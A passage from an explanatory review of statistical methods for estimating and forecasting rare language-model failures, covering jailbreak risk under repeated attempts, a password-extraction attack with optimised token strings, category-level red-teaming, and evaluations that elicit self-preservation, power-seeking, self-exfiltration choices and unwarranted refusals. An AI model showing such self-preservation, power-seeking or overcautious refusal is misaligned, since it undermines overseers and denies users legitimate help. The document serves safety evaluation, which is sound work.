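| 1,000 prompts with responses of at least 878 tokens | 1,719 tokens | 0.1 |
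| 1,000 prompts with responses of at least 1,719 tokens | 8,118 tokens | 0.1 |
| 1,000 prompts with responses of at least 8,118 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 0.335 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^-4, or about one prompt in 3,000.

RareTrap fills each row after the first by starting Markov chains from the 100 prompts that reached the new length. Each step slightly changes a prompt's underlying numbers in a way that preserves the normal distribution. RareTrap accepts the change only if the response is still long enough, and otherwise keeps the old prompt. Each of these rows needs 900 new responses, so the whole estimate took 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 responses.

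If all the prompts in a row were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate. Direct counting would need about 103,000 responses to match that. The real error is larger because prompts in the same chain resemble each other. Ties can also bias the estimate, because if many responses have exactly the cut-off length, more than a tenth of the responses may reach it, but the product still uses 0.1.

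Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct counting in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from counting. They make no claim about its accuracy for probabilities much smaller than those in these cases.

This table gives the estimated share of prompts that lead to outputs of at least 20,000 tokens. The ten open-weight models used greedy decoding, and the two commercial ones used their providers' default sampling.

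| Model | Prompts from the model's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | not tested | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | not tested | 1.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
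| Qwen3 14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | not tested | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | not tested | 0.034% |

Several models failed often enough that no rare-event method was necessary. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause a failure, RareTrap stops and reports the observed share of failures. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests of open-weight models. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the entire limit, so the model returned no visible text.

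Claude's failure rate is low partly because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. Assuming none of the blocked prompts would count as failures, the rate among the remaining 27% is about 0.12%, close to that of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Both rates are correct, but the lower one describes the model together with its filter.

### Whether the population resembles real use

Hardly anyone sends a chatbot 40 random tokens. Simulated roads, arithmetic templates and graphs of harmful questions may be closer to real use, but they too are populations that researchers constructed. How much a certificate implies about users depends on how far the two distributions differ. Let D be the distribution tested and U the distribution of users' prompts. If no prompt is more than c times as likely under U as under D, then

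F_U = Σ_x U(x) f(x) ≤ c Σ_x D(x) f(x) = c F_D.

With c = 10, a certified failure rate below 1 in 1,000 guarantees a rate below 1 in 100 in use. If users send prompts that D can never produce, no finite c exists, and the certificate guarantees nothing about those prompts.

ARC suggests making D "wide enough" to give some probability to every prompt that could occur in use, in order to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a distribution that wide must give most prompts a tiny probability. If D draws 20 tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000, each prompt has a probability of 10^-100. If one user in 1,000 sends a particular prompt, c is at least 10^97, and only a certified rate below 10^-97 would give a useful guarantee. No method that has to find failing prompts by sampling can establish such a rate. This makes extrapolation attractive, despite its weaker results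 so far.

Eshra and colleagues accept the objection. They describe their distributions as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models on the same prompts, and say they don't estimate how common the failures are in deployment. Their data allow a small check of whether such comparisons hold across prompt populations, because they tested two models with prompts from two external helpers. Qwen3.8 produced overlong responses 55 times as often as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with one helper and 13 times as often with the other. For repetition, Nemotron was worse with both helpers, by factors of 1.2 and 7 respectively. The ranking for each failure was the same with both helpers, although the size of the gap changed. Two models are too few to show that rankings usually stay the same.

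They also argue that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution. This is reasonable for random text, since no random prompt needs a 20,000-token response. But it can't hold for all distributions, because one containing only successful jailbreaks would give a failure rate near 100%.

Wang and colleagues argue that their conversations follow strategies an attacker would naturally use, and they note that testers can substitute other distributions. The adaptive version does resemble what a persistent attacker would do, but a comparison with recorded attacks would be better evidence. The bias certificates avoid the problem because they cover only particular questions with particular kinds of prefix.

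Testers can make a certificate more useful by reporting a separate failure rate for each part of the population. Readers can then calculate the average for their own mix of prompts. On the juggling problem, for example, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures involved the fraction 2/7, so users who chose that fraction ten times as often as the template does would see more than eight times the failure rate. The same applies to scenes with and without a barrier. Reweighting can't add prompts that the population lacks. Drawing prompts from real conversations would supply them, but counting failures directly on those prompts would again miss the rarest ones.

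## Forecasting failures at a larger scale than the test

A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts before release and then receive 100,000 in a day. If one prompt in 20,000 is of a kind on which the model often fails, the test has only a 5% chance of including one, while the day's traffic will probably include about five. The test also can't rule out a much higher share. Even if none of the 1,000 test prompts has a failure probability above 10%, the 95% upper bound on the share of such prompts is 0.3%, or about 300 of the 100,000.

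In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of the 100,000 prompts from the test results. They measure each test prompt's probability of failure instead of recording a single pass or fail. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses and one that fails once in a trillion would both pass an ordinary test, but measuring their probabilities distinguishes them. How these probabilities rise towards the worst test prompts gives some indication of how often the worst prompts in a larger set will fail.

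### A line through the ten worst prompts

The method converts each failure probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. It can take any value, so extending a trend in the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the survival probability, the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

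log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The tester pairs the i-th highest of m test scores with a survival probability of i/(m + 1), and fits a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it correctly.) The corresponding failure probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

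Suppose that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. The score that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds is −2.22, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, and

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41,

which is a failure probability of 1.7%. The worst test prompt failed about once in 10,000 responses, and the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about once in 60.

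The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For most common distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For the Gumbel family, log S is close to a straight line far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel case partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line continues. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that log S curves for normal and lognormal distributions, among others.

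### Three quantities to forecast

Worst-prompt risk is the highest failure probability among n prompts, max f(x_i). The 1.7% above is a forecast of this quantity.

A developer may instead want the share of prompts whose failure probability is above some threshold, such as 10%. The line gives this share directly. A failure probability of 10% has a score of −0.83, and in the example S(−0.83) is about 1 in 2.6 million.

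If each of the n prompts gets one response, the chance of any failure is

1 − Π_i (1 − f(x_i)).

Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure by simulation. They draw a failure probability for every prompt in the deployment, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the line for extreme ones. In the example, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 responses is about 12%, although the forecast failure probability for the worst single prompt is only 1.7%. Averaged over random sets of n prompts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − F)^n, where F is the population failure rate, so forecasting this chance is equivalent to forecasting F, which is about 1.3 in a million here.

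### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained without safety restrictions wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get an answer. The researchers divided these prompts at random into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, and forecast the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test scores and assumes they follow a normal distribution.

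A second set of forecasts used harmless-looking system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant. Here the model fails if it chooses the power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Error of the line | Error of the log-normal model |
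|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk, one exact harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, one revealing word | 100 to 1,000 | All generated prompts | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, one exact harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, multiple-choice questions | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

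An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such large misses are possible because the probability of one exact sentence can be as low as 10^-40, but errors at that level have little practical importance. The small errors in the last row also need careful interpretation, because probabilities that are already high leave little room for error. When the misaligned answer was not the more likely one for any test prompt, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal model.

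Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error in worst-prompt risk was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on deployment size, compared with about 2 for most forecasts from 100 prompts. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, says 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but this covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Across all settings, the figure was 72%.

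The line was too low in 34% of these forecasts, and the log-normal model was too low in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if its forecasts are too low 50% of the time. But even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because each of n prompts has a 1 in n chance of exceeding it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. Their line therefore tends to overestimate. In a safety test, overestimating is less dangerous than underestimating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily while still giving an honest estimate the best expected score.

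The probability of an exact sentence is quick to compute, but a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response containing a revealing word as harmful. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17, about a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47. The forecasts anticipated 75% of the cases in which the model failed on the worst prompt less than half the time in the test but more than half the time in deployment. Rare-event estimation could reduce the computation needed for such measurements.

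### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

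They trace the errors to three causes. One is chance, because the line depends on only ten scores. Even if the true tail is exactly straight, an efficient estimate of the spread of its scores has a standard error of about a third of the true spread. In the example above, holding the line fixed at the worst test prompt and changing the spread by a third in either direction moves the forecast from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, with ten scores and the usual survival probabilities, chance also raises the forecast on average, which fits the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

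Forecasts can also fail because the scores curve away from the line beyond the test. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. A test of 1,000 prompts may not reach the part of the tail where the scores start to follow a straight line.

The forecast can also be far off if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in a string of tokens optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and no analysis of them can reveal how the model responds to the rare ones.

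To make the forecast more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the highest scores in large sets of prompts lie closer to the line fitted to small sets. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. On the toxic prompts, a version of the fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about three. The improved forecast applies only to the fine-tuned model, so the developer must deploy that model instead of the original. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

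### Predictions for unseen wordings

Angell and colleagues made a prediction that doesn't depend on a fitted line. They used their failure-probability estimates for 7,725 prompts, 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. A random 30% served as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. If G(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

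1 − G(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 100 new prompts include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%.

This success is weak evidence about how well the method works for prompts worse than any in the test. If no test prompt exceeds τ, G(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many prompts arrive. The random split also made the task easier. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request fall on the deployment side is 0.7^25, about 1 in 7,500, so almost every deployment request also had a rewording in the test. The experiment shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of requests already in the test. Putting all rewordings of a request on the same side would test whether it also works for new requests.

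### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Risk also grows when people try the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this growth with a method called SABER, which uses fewer than N attempts at each request to predict the share of requests that will fail at least once in N attempts.

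The obvious prediction takes the observed failure rate of each request and computes 1 − (1 − rate)^N. A request with no failures in 100 attempts then has a predicted risk of zero forever. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this kind of estimate is biased. SABER instead assumes that the chance θ of a failure per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, and fits α and β to the counts for all requests together. The expected share of requests with no failure after N attempts is then

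E[(1 − θ)^N] ≈ C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If a share R_n of requests has failed at least once in n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n)(n/N)^α.

With R_100 = 70% and α = 0.3, the predicted share is 85% after 1,000 attempts and 92% after 10,000. A small α means that many requests have very low failure probabilities, so the share rises slowly.

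Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, though usually by less than three points, while the obvious method's were too low in 11.

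The prediction depends on the shape of the Beta distribution near zero, where there is little data. A hundred attempts at a request aren't enough to tell whether it fails once in 10,000 attempts or never. If a quarter of all requests never fail, the share that fail at least once can't rise above 75%, yet the formula still predicts 92% after 10,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues describe an extended model with a separate group of requests that never fail. Their confidence intervals allow for sampling error in α, but not for the possibility that the Beta distribution is wrong. With a standard error of 0.05 in α, the prediction of 85% after 1,000 attempts has an interval of about 81% to 88%.

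*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a straight line fitted to a few attempts can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the share of requests without a failure after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 13% after ten. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts 0.2% after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up most of the share. Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution, and they make more attempts on the requests that have failed least, since those determine the long-run curve.

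Both models assume that attempts are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same from one attempt to the next. This assumption doesn't hold when an attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks.

### Checking a forecast

A checkable forecast needs the same details as any other bounded claim, plus the number of future prompts and an acceptable error. Its author has to set all of these before seeing the deployment data. For example, the forecast "The worst of the next 100,000 prompts from this source will have a failure probability between 0.2% and 20%" can turn out to be false.

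The worst prompt is a single random result, so it is only a weak check on the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum report errors only for the worst prompt, but they point out that the next-worst prompts in the same deployment can be used to check the forecast for smaller deployments. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the tenth-worst should lie near Q(10,000) and the hundredth-worst near Q(1,000). A developer can start making these comparisons while the deployment is still small, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as prompts arrive.

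A forecast can also fail because the prompts change between testing and deployment. In the simulated deployments, both sets of prompts came from the same pool. For the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum also tried drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two prompt distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their worst prompts.

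Users also change their prompts in response to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. Forecasts from recorded conversations can account for adaptations people have already made, but not those they will make to a new model.

### A weaker claim than a confidence bound

A 95% confidence bound on the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold requires random draws and correct measurements, but no assumption about how failure probabilities are distributed. A forecast requires the same draws and an assumption about how the tail of the distribution continues where the test has no data.

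In the example, none of the 1,000 test prompts had a failure probability above 10%. The confidence bound allows up to 3 such prompts in 1,000, while the line predicts 1 in 2.6 million, a share nearly 8,000 times smaller. That reduction depends entirely on the line staying straight far beyond the test. An error bar around the line would show how uncertain a and b are, assuming the line is straight, but it would not test that assumption. Jones and colleagues leave such error bars to future work.

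Past accuracy doesn't make the forecast a bound either. The 72% success rate comes from particular Claude models and machine-written prompts, and the toxic prompts gave a different result. A developer can still use a forecast to decide where to test further. If it predicts that some prompt will cause failures half the time, testers can search for that prompt and sample responses to confirm the danger. If it predicts no serious failure among a billion prompts, a test of 1,000 cannot confirm that, so the developer still needs safeguards in case the forecast is wrong.

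## Finding and testing the conditions under which models fail

Even an accurate forecast of how often a model will fail doesn't tell its developer what to fix. The developer also needs to know what the dangerous prompts have in common. The claim "the model makes sexist jokes when users ask for funny names for women's courses" describes a failure condition. It becomes testable if anyone can decide whether a prompt fits the description, and if the claim includes two rates. Let C be the description and D a prompt distribution. Then C is a failure condition with rates p and q if

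F(C) ≥ p and F(not C) ≤ q, with p greater than q,

where F(C) is the average failure probability of the prompts from D that fit C, and F(not C) is the average for the rest. If a share s of all prompts fits C, the population failure rate is

F = s · F(C) + (1 − s) · F(not C).

A useful condition has to be specific enough to predict failures and broad enough to occur again. Suppose that a model fails on 1,000 of a million prompts:

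| Condition | Prompts that fit | Failures among them | Rate inside | Rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact text of one failing prompt | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| A request for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.07% |
| A request for a list | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% | 0.075% |

Perhaps nobody will ever type the exact text again. Requests for lists account for 40% of the failures, but 499 out of 500 list requests get a good response, so knowing that a user wants a list hardly helps predict a failure. A filter for the car-market requests would prevent 300 failures but would also block 700 good responses.

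A tester could also write a condition that lists all 1,000 failing prompts, joined by "or". The failure rate would be 100% for prompts that meet the condition and 0% for the rest, but only on the data it came from. A condition should therefore be short.

### A search over categories of queries

Automated searches for failures often optimise one prompt at a time and end with a text that no user would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search over categories of queries instead. One category combines two attributes, "The query is in Chinese" and "The query asks about family roles." The work, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks for violations of 12 principles from the company's constitution for Claude, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."

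The search uses three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The first, the category generator, writes descriptions like the one above. To train it, Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each message with ten attributes, and combined one to four of those attributes into a category. They trained the second, the query generator, to do the reverse and write a realistic message that fits a given category.

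The third component is a scorer for each principle, trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's judgments of which of two exchanges was worse. If two exchanges differ in score by d, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is worse is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 88% for a gap of 2 and 99.3% for a gap of 5. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score can't be converted into a failure rate. A category's score is the mean over 16 queries, with one response each.

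Rahn and colleagues use two search algorithms. Category-Level RL trains the category generator by reinforcement learning, so that it writes high-scoring descriptions more often. The query generator stays fixed, which keeps the queries natural. Query-Category Iteration keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring exchanges and, without any training, has Claude write five attributes that their queries share. It then tries 240 new queries and updates the pool. A sixth of the new queries come from random categories and the rest from random subsets of the five attributes. Fifteen of these searches run in parallel.

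For comparison, they drew categories at random and kept the best. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the model, enough for 6,400 random categories. This table shows the best category's score for Llama 3.1 8B on five of the principles, averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| The model should avoid | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
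|---|---|---|---|
| Advocating AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Endorsing conspiracy theories | 0.16 | 10.4 | 9.14 |
| Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Supporting unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Rahn and colleagues searched seven models, but this comparison covers four: Llama on all 12 principles, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 Mini on four each. Both algorithms beat random categories in all 24 combinations of model and principle. Category-Level RL scored higher than Query-Category Iteration in 19 of them.

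The comparison allowed queries that openly ask for bad behaviour, which weakens it as evidence about ordinary users. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the principle against abuse, one winning category has more than ten attributes, including instructions to be aggressive and to swear in Spanish. To find failures on innocent queries, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gives the lowest score to any query that asks for a violation too explicitly. With the filter, they found that GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons when asked for prison survival items, and that Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, where trade is unofficial but legal. They don't compare the filtered searches with random categories.

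### Why the best category looks worse than it is

When many categories are tested, the one with the highest observed failure rate looks worse than it is, as does a topic that a tester picks after looking at the data. If all 6,400 random categories had a true failure rate of 5%, there would be a 99.6% chance that at least one of them failed on five or more of its 16 queries, an observed rate of 31% or higher.

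The same bias exists when some categories really are worse, because the highest observed failure rate usually belongs to a bad category where the model also happened to fail more than usual. Search algorithms add to the bias by using these inflated rates to decide where to look next. The bias can hardly explain why the two algorithms beat random categories, since chance also inflates the rate of the best random category. But the tester still needs new queries to estimate the failure rate of the category the search found.

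### Testing a topic, a language and a list format

One category for Llama 3.1 8B is queries in Chinese that ask for a timeline of future technology over hundreds or thousands of years. In one response, AI becomes humanity's ruler in the 24th century. According to a summary by Rahn and colleagues, queries about technological timelines are far more likely to produce such content when they are in Chinese and request a sequential list. Rahn and colleagues give no rates for the separate attributes, so the counts below are invented to show how a tester could check the claim. A failure is a response that predicts that AI will rule humanity.

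| Queries | Responses | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline, Chinese, list (from the search) | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Timeline, Chinese, list (fresh) | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| Random queries outside the category | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Timeline, English, list | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |
| Timeline, Chinese, prose | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |
| Timeline, English, prose | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Another topic, Chinese, list | 200 | 0 | 0% |

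On fresh queries, the estimated failure rate inside the category fell from 56% to 24%. Clopper–Pearson bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, put the rate at 18% or more inside the category and below 0.4% outside it. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so the category is a failure condition with p = 18% and q = 0.4%.

To find out what each of the three attributes contributes, the tester changes one at a time. The failures disappear without the topic and become much rarer without either Chinese or the list. The control group outside the category doesn't show that all three attributes matter. English requests for prose timelines fail 25 times as often as random queries, so a description that mentioned only the topic would also pass that test.

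The tester can also ask whether language and format reinforce each other. Among prose requests, Chinese raises the failure rate by 7 percentage points, and among English requests, a list raises it by 3. If these effects added, Chinese lists would fail 12.5% of the time. The observed rate is 24%, which is 11.5 points higher, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 20 points for the difference. But if the effects multiplied, the expected rate would be 21%, close to the observed rate. A tester who claims that attributes "interact" should therefore state whether the comparison is with the rate expected if effects add or if they multiply.

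A test could show a false language effect if the judge detects the failure more reliably in Chinese than in English, or if the query generator writes about different topics in the two languages. A tester can reduce the first risk by having people check the judge's labels in both languages, and the second by using translations of the same queries.

Rahn and colleagues ran similar tests on a few of their categories. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its responses to queries that were in Russian, asked for the disadvantages of Paris, appealed to the experience of tourists, and specified how many points to give. The researchers replaced each attribute with five alternatives, such as another language or city, and every replacement lowered the rate. For another category, they deleted attributes instead, which is a weaker test because a generator that no longer has to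 write in Chinese may still do so.

A test that changes an attribute also needs a control, because any edit can change a model's response, as the experiments with reworded prompts showed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. They then repeated an earlier analysis that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases of similar length as the control, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six if each test used the usual 5% level.

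The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Yang, Levy and colleagues also recommend comparing the model's probabilities for each answer, because counting changed answers misses shifts that leave the most likely answer the same, such as a drop from 95% to 85%.

### Accidental links from post-training

A language or a list format has no obvious connection with AI rule. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models learn such links by accident in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also learn incidental features of each dataset. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, the model may respond to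 formal language with code.

Murray and colleagues' best evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. One collection in that data teaches the model to reject false premises, and about 250 of its examples are questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejected true premises in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers then trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true premises. Both changes made the model reject fewer true premises, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result.

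They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of another Tülu 3 collection, whose answers are short. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average and often answered with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

Outsiders can observe a commercial model's failures but can't trace them to its training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 responds to "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. In 20 attempts at each wording, it rejected the sum every time for "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never for "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The description "asks whether a true sum is right" therefore covers both wordings that failed every time and one that never failed, and Murray and colleagues found no pattern that separates them.

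Murray and colleagues found such cases with SURF, a simpler search over attributes. It combines up to five attributes into a prompt, has a judge score the response from 0 to 100, and then chooses attributes more often if they appeared in high-scoring prompts. For Haiku 4.5, all 75 prompts that the search returned led to an unwarranted refusal, but this doesn't measure how often Haiku refuses ordinary requests. To check that the failures weren't flukes, they reworded each of the 45 best prompts from each search 20 times and drew 100 responses to each version. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than before the rewording. Luck in the search can't explain that result, but the test covers only prompts similar to those the search selected.

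Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the Claude models' failure rates. A failure condition found through the API without a system prompt may therefore matter little on Claude.ai.

### Measuring a behaviour across generated scenarios

Once a search has suggested a worrying behaviour, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates measuring it in many situations. The tester supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. One AI agent works out what to measure, another writes scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, a third plays the user and any tools in each scenario, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

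Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including self-preservation and agreement with users' delusions, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To validate Bloom, they gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

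An elicitation rate is measured on scenarios that Bloom writes to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate among users. The rate also depends on the settings. One model was altered to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about one point above the original model's when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and about six points above when other agents did. Rankings of four Claude models for bias in their own favour were fairly stable when the number of examples or the conversation length changed, but much less stable when the evaluating agent reasoned for longer.

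Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to report the configuration with every rate. Comparing two models under one configuration is safer than interpreting either rate alone. Some configurations also produce several variants of each scenario, for instance 50 conversations from ten scenarios, and the error bar should be calculated with each scenario as a cluster. Bloom's conversations are not suited to changing one attribute at a time, because the agent that generates them improvises. A tester who needs to do that can fix the exact prompts.

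### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

A failure condition identifies prompts on which a model fails more often. An explanation is a claim that some feature of those prompts causes the failures. *Sample binary causal claims*, a page of examples from a study of such explanations, begins with a programming question about a field called relatedReviews. In 22 of 30 responses, the model wrote related_reviews instead, which would cause an error. The proposed explanation was that the model converts a field name to the framework's usual style when the name consists of meaningful words. If so, a meaningless name should prevent the conversion. When the researchers' software renamed the field xyzFooBar, the error occurred in none of 30 responses.

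The software also tested rival explanations. Changing the style of the other field names made little difference, and the model still made the error about 57% of the time. The error disappeared when the same name belonged to an ordinary Python class, so a general bias against that naming style can't be the cause.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, software that draws 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. From these, Karvonen and colleagues derive claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the observed change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between.

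With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, chance can easily shift the difference by 12 points when the rates are near 50%. The thresholds are far apart to allow for this. An edit with a real effect of exactly 30 points would be labelled true about 7% of the time, labelled false about 11% of the time, and excluded otherwise. A "false" label therefore means that the edit probably has a small effect, not that it has none.

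Researchers can also use the labels to grade other ways of explaining a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to it, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Descriptions of the model's internal activity from three different tools didn't improve the predictor's accuracy. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the true claims.

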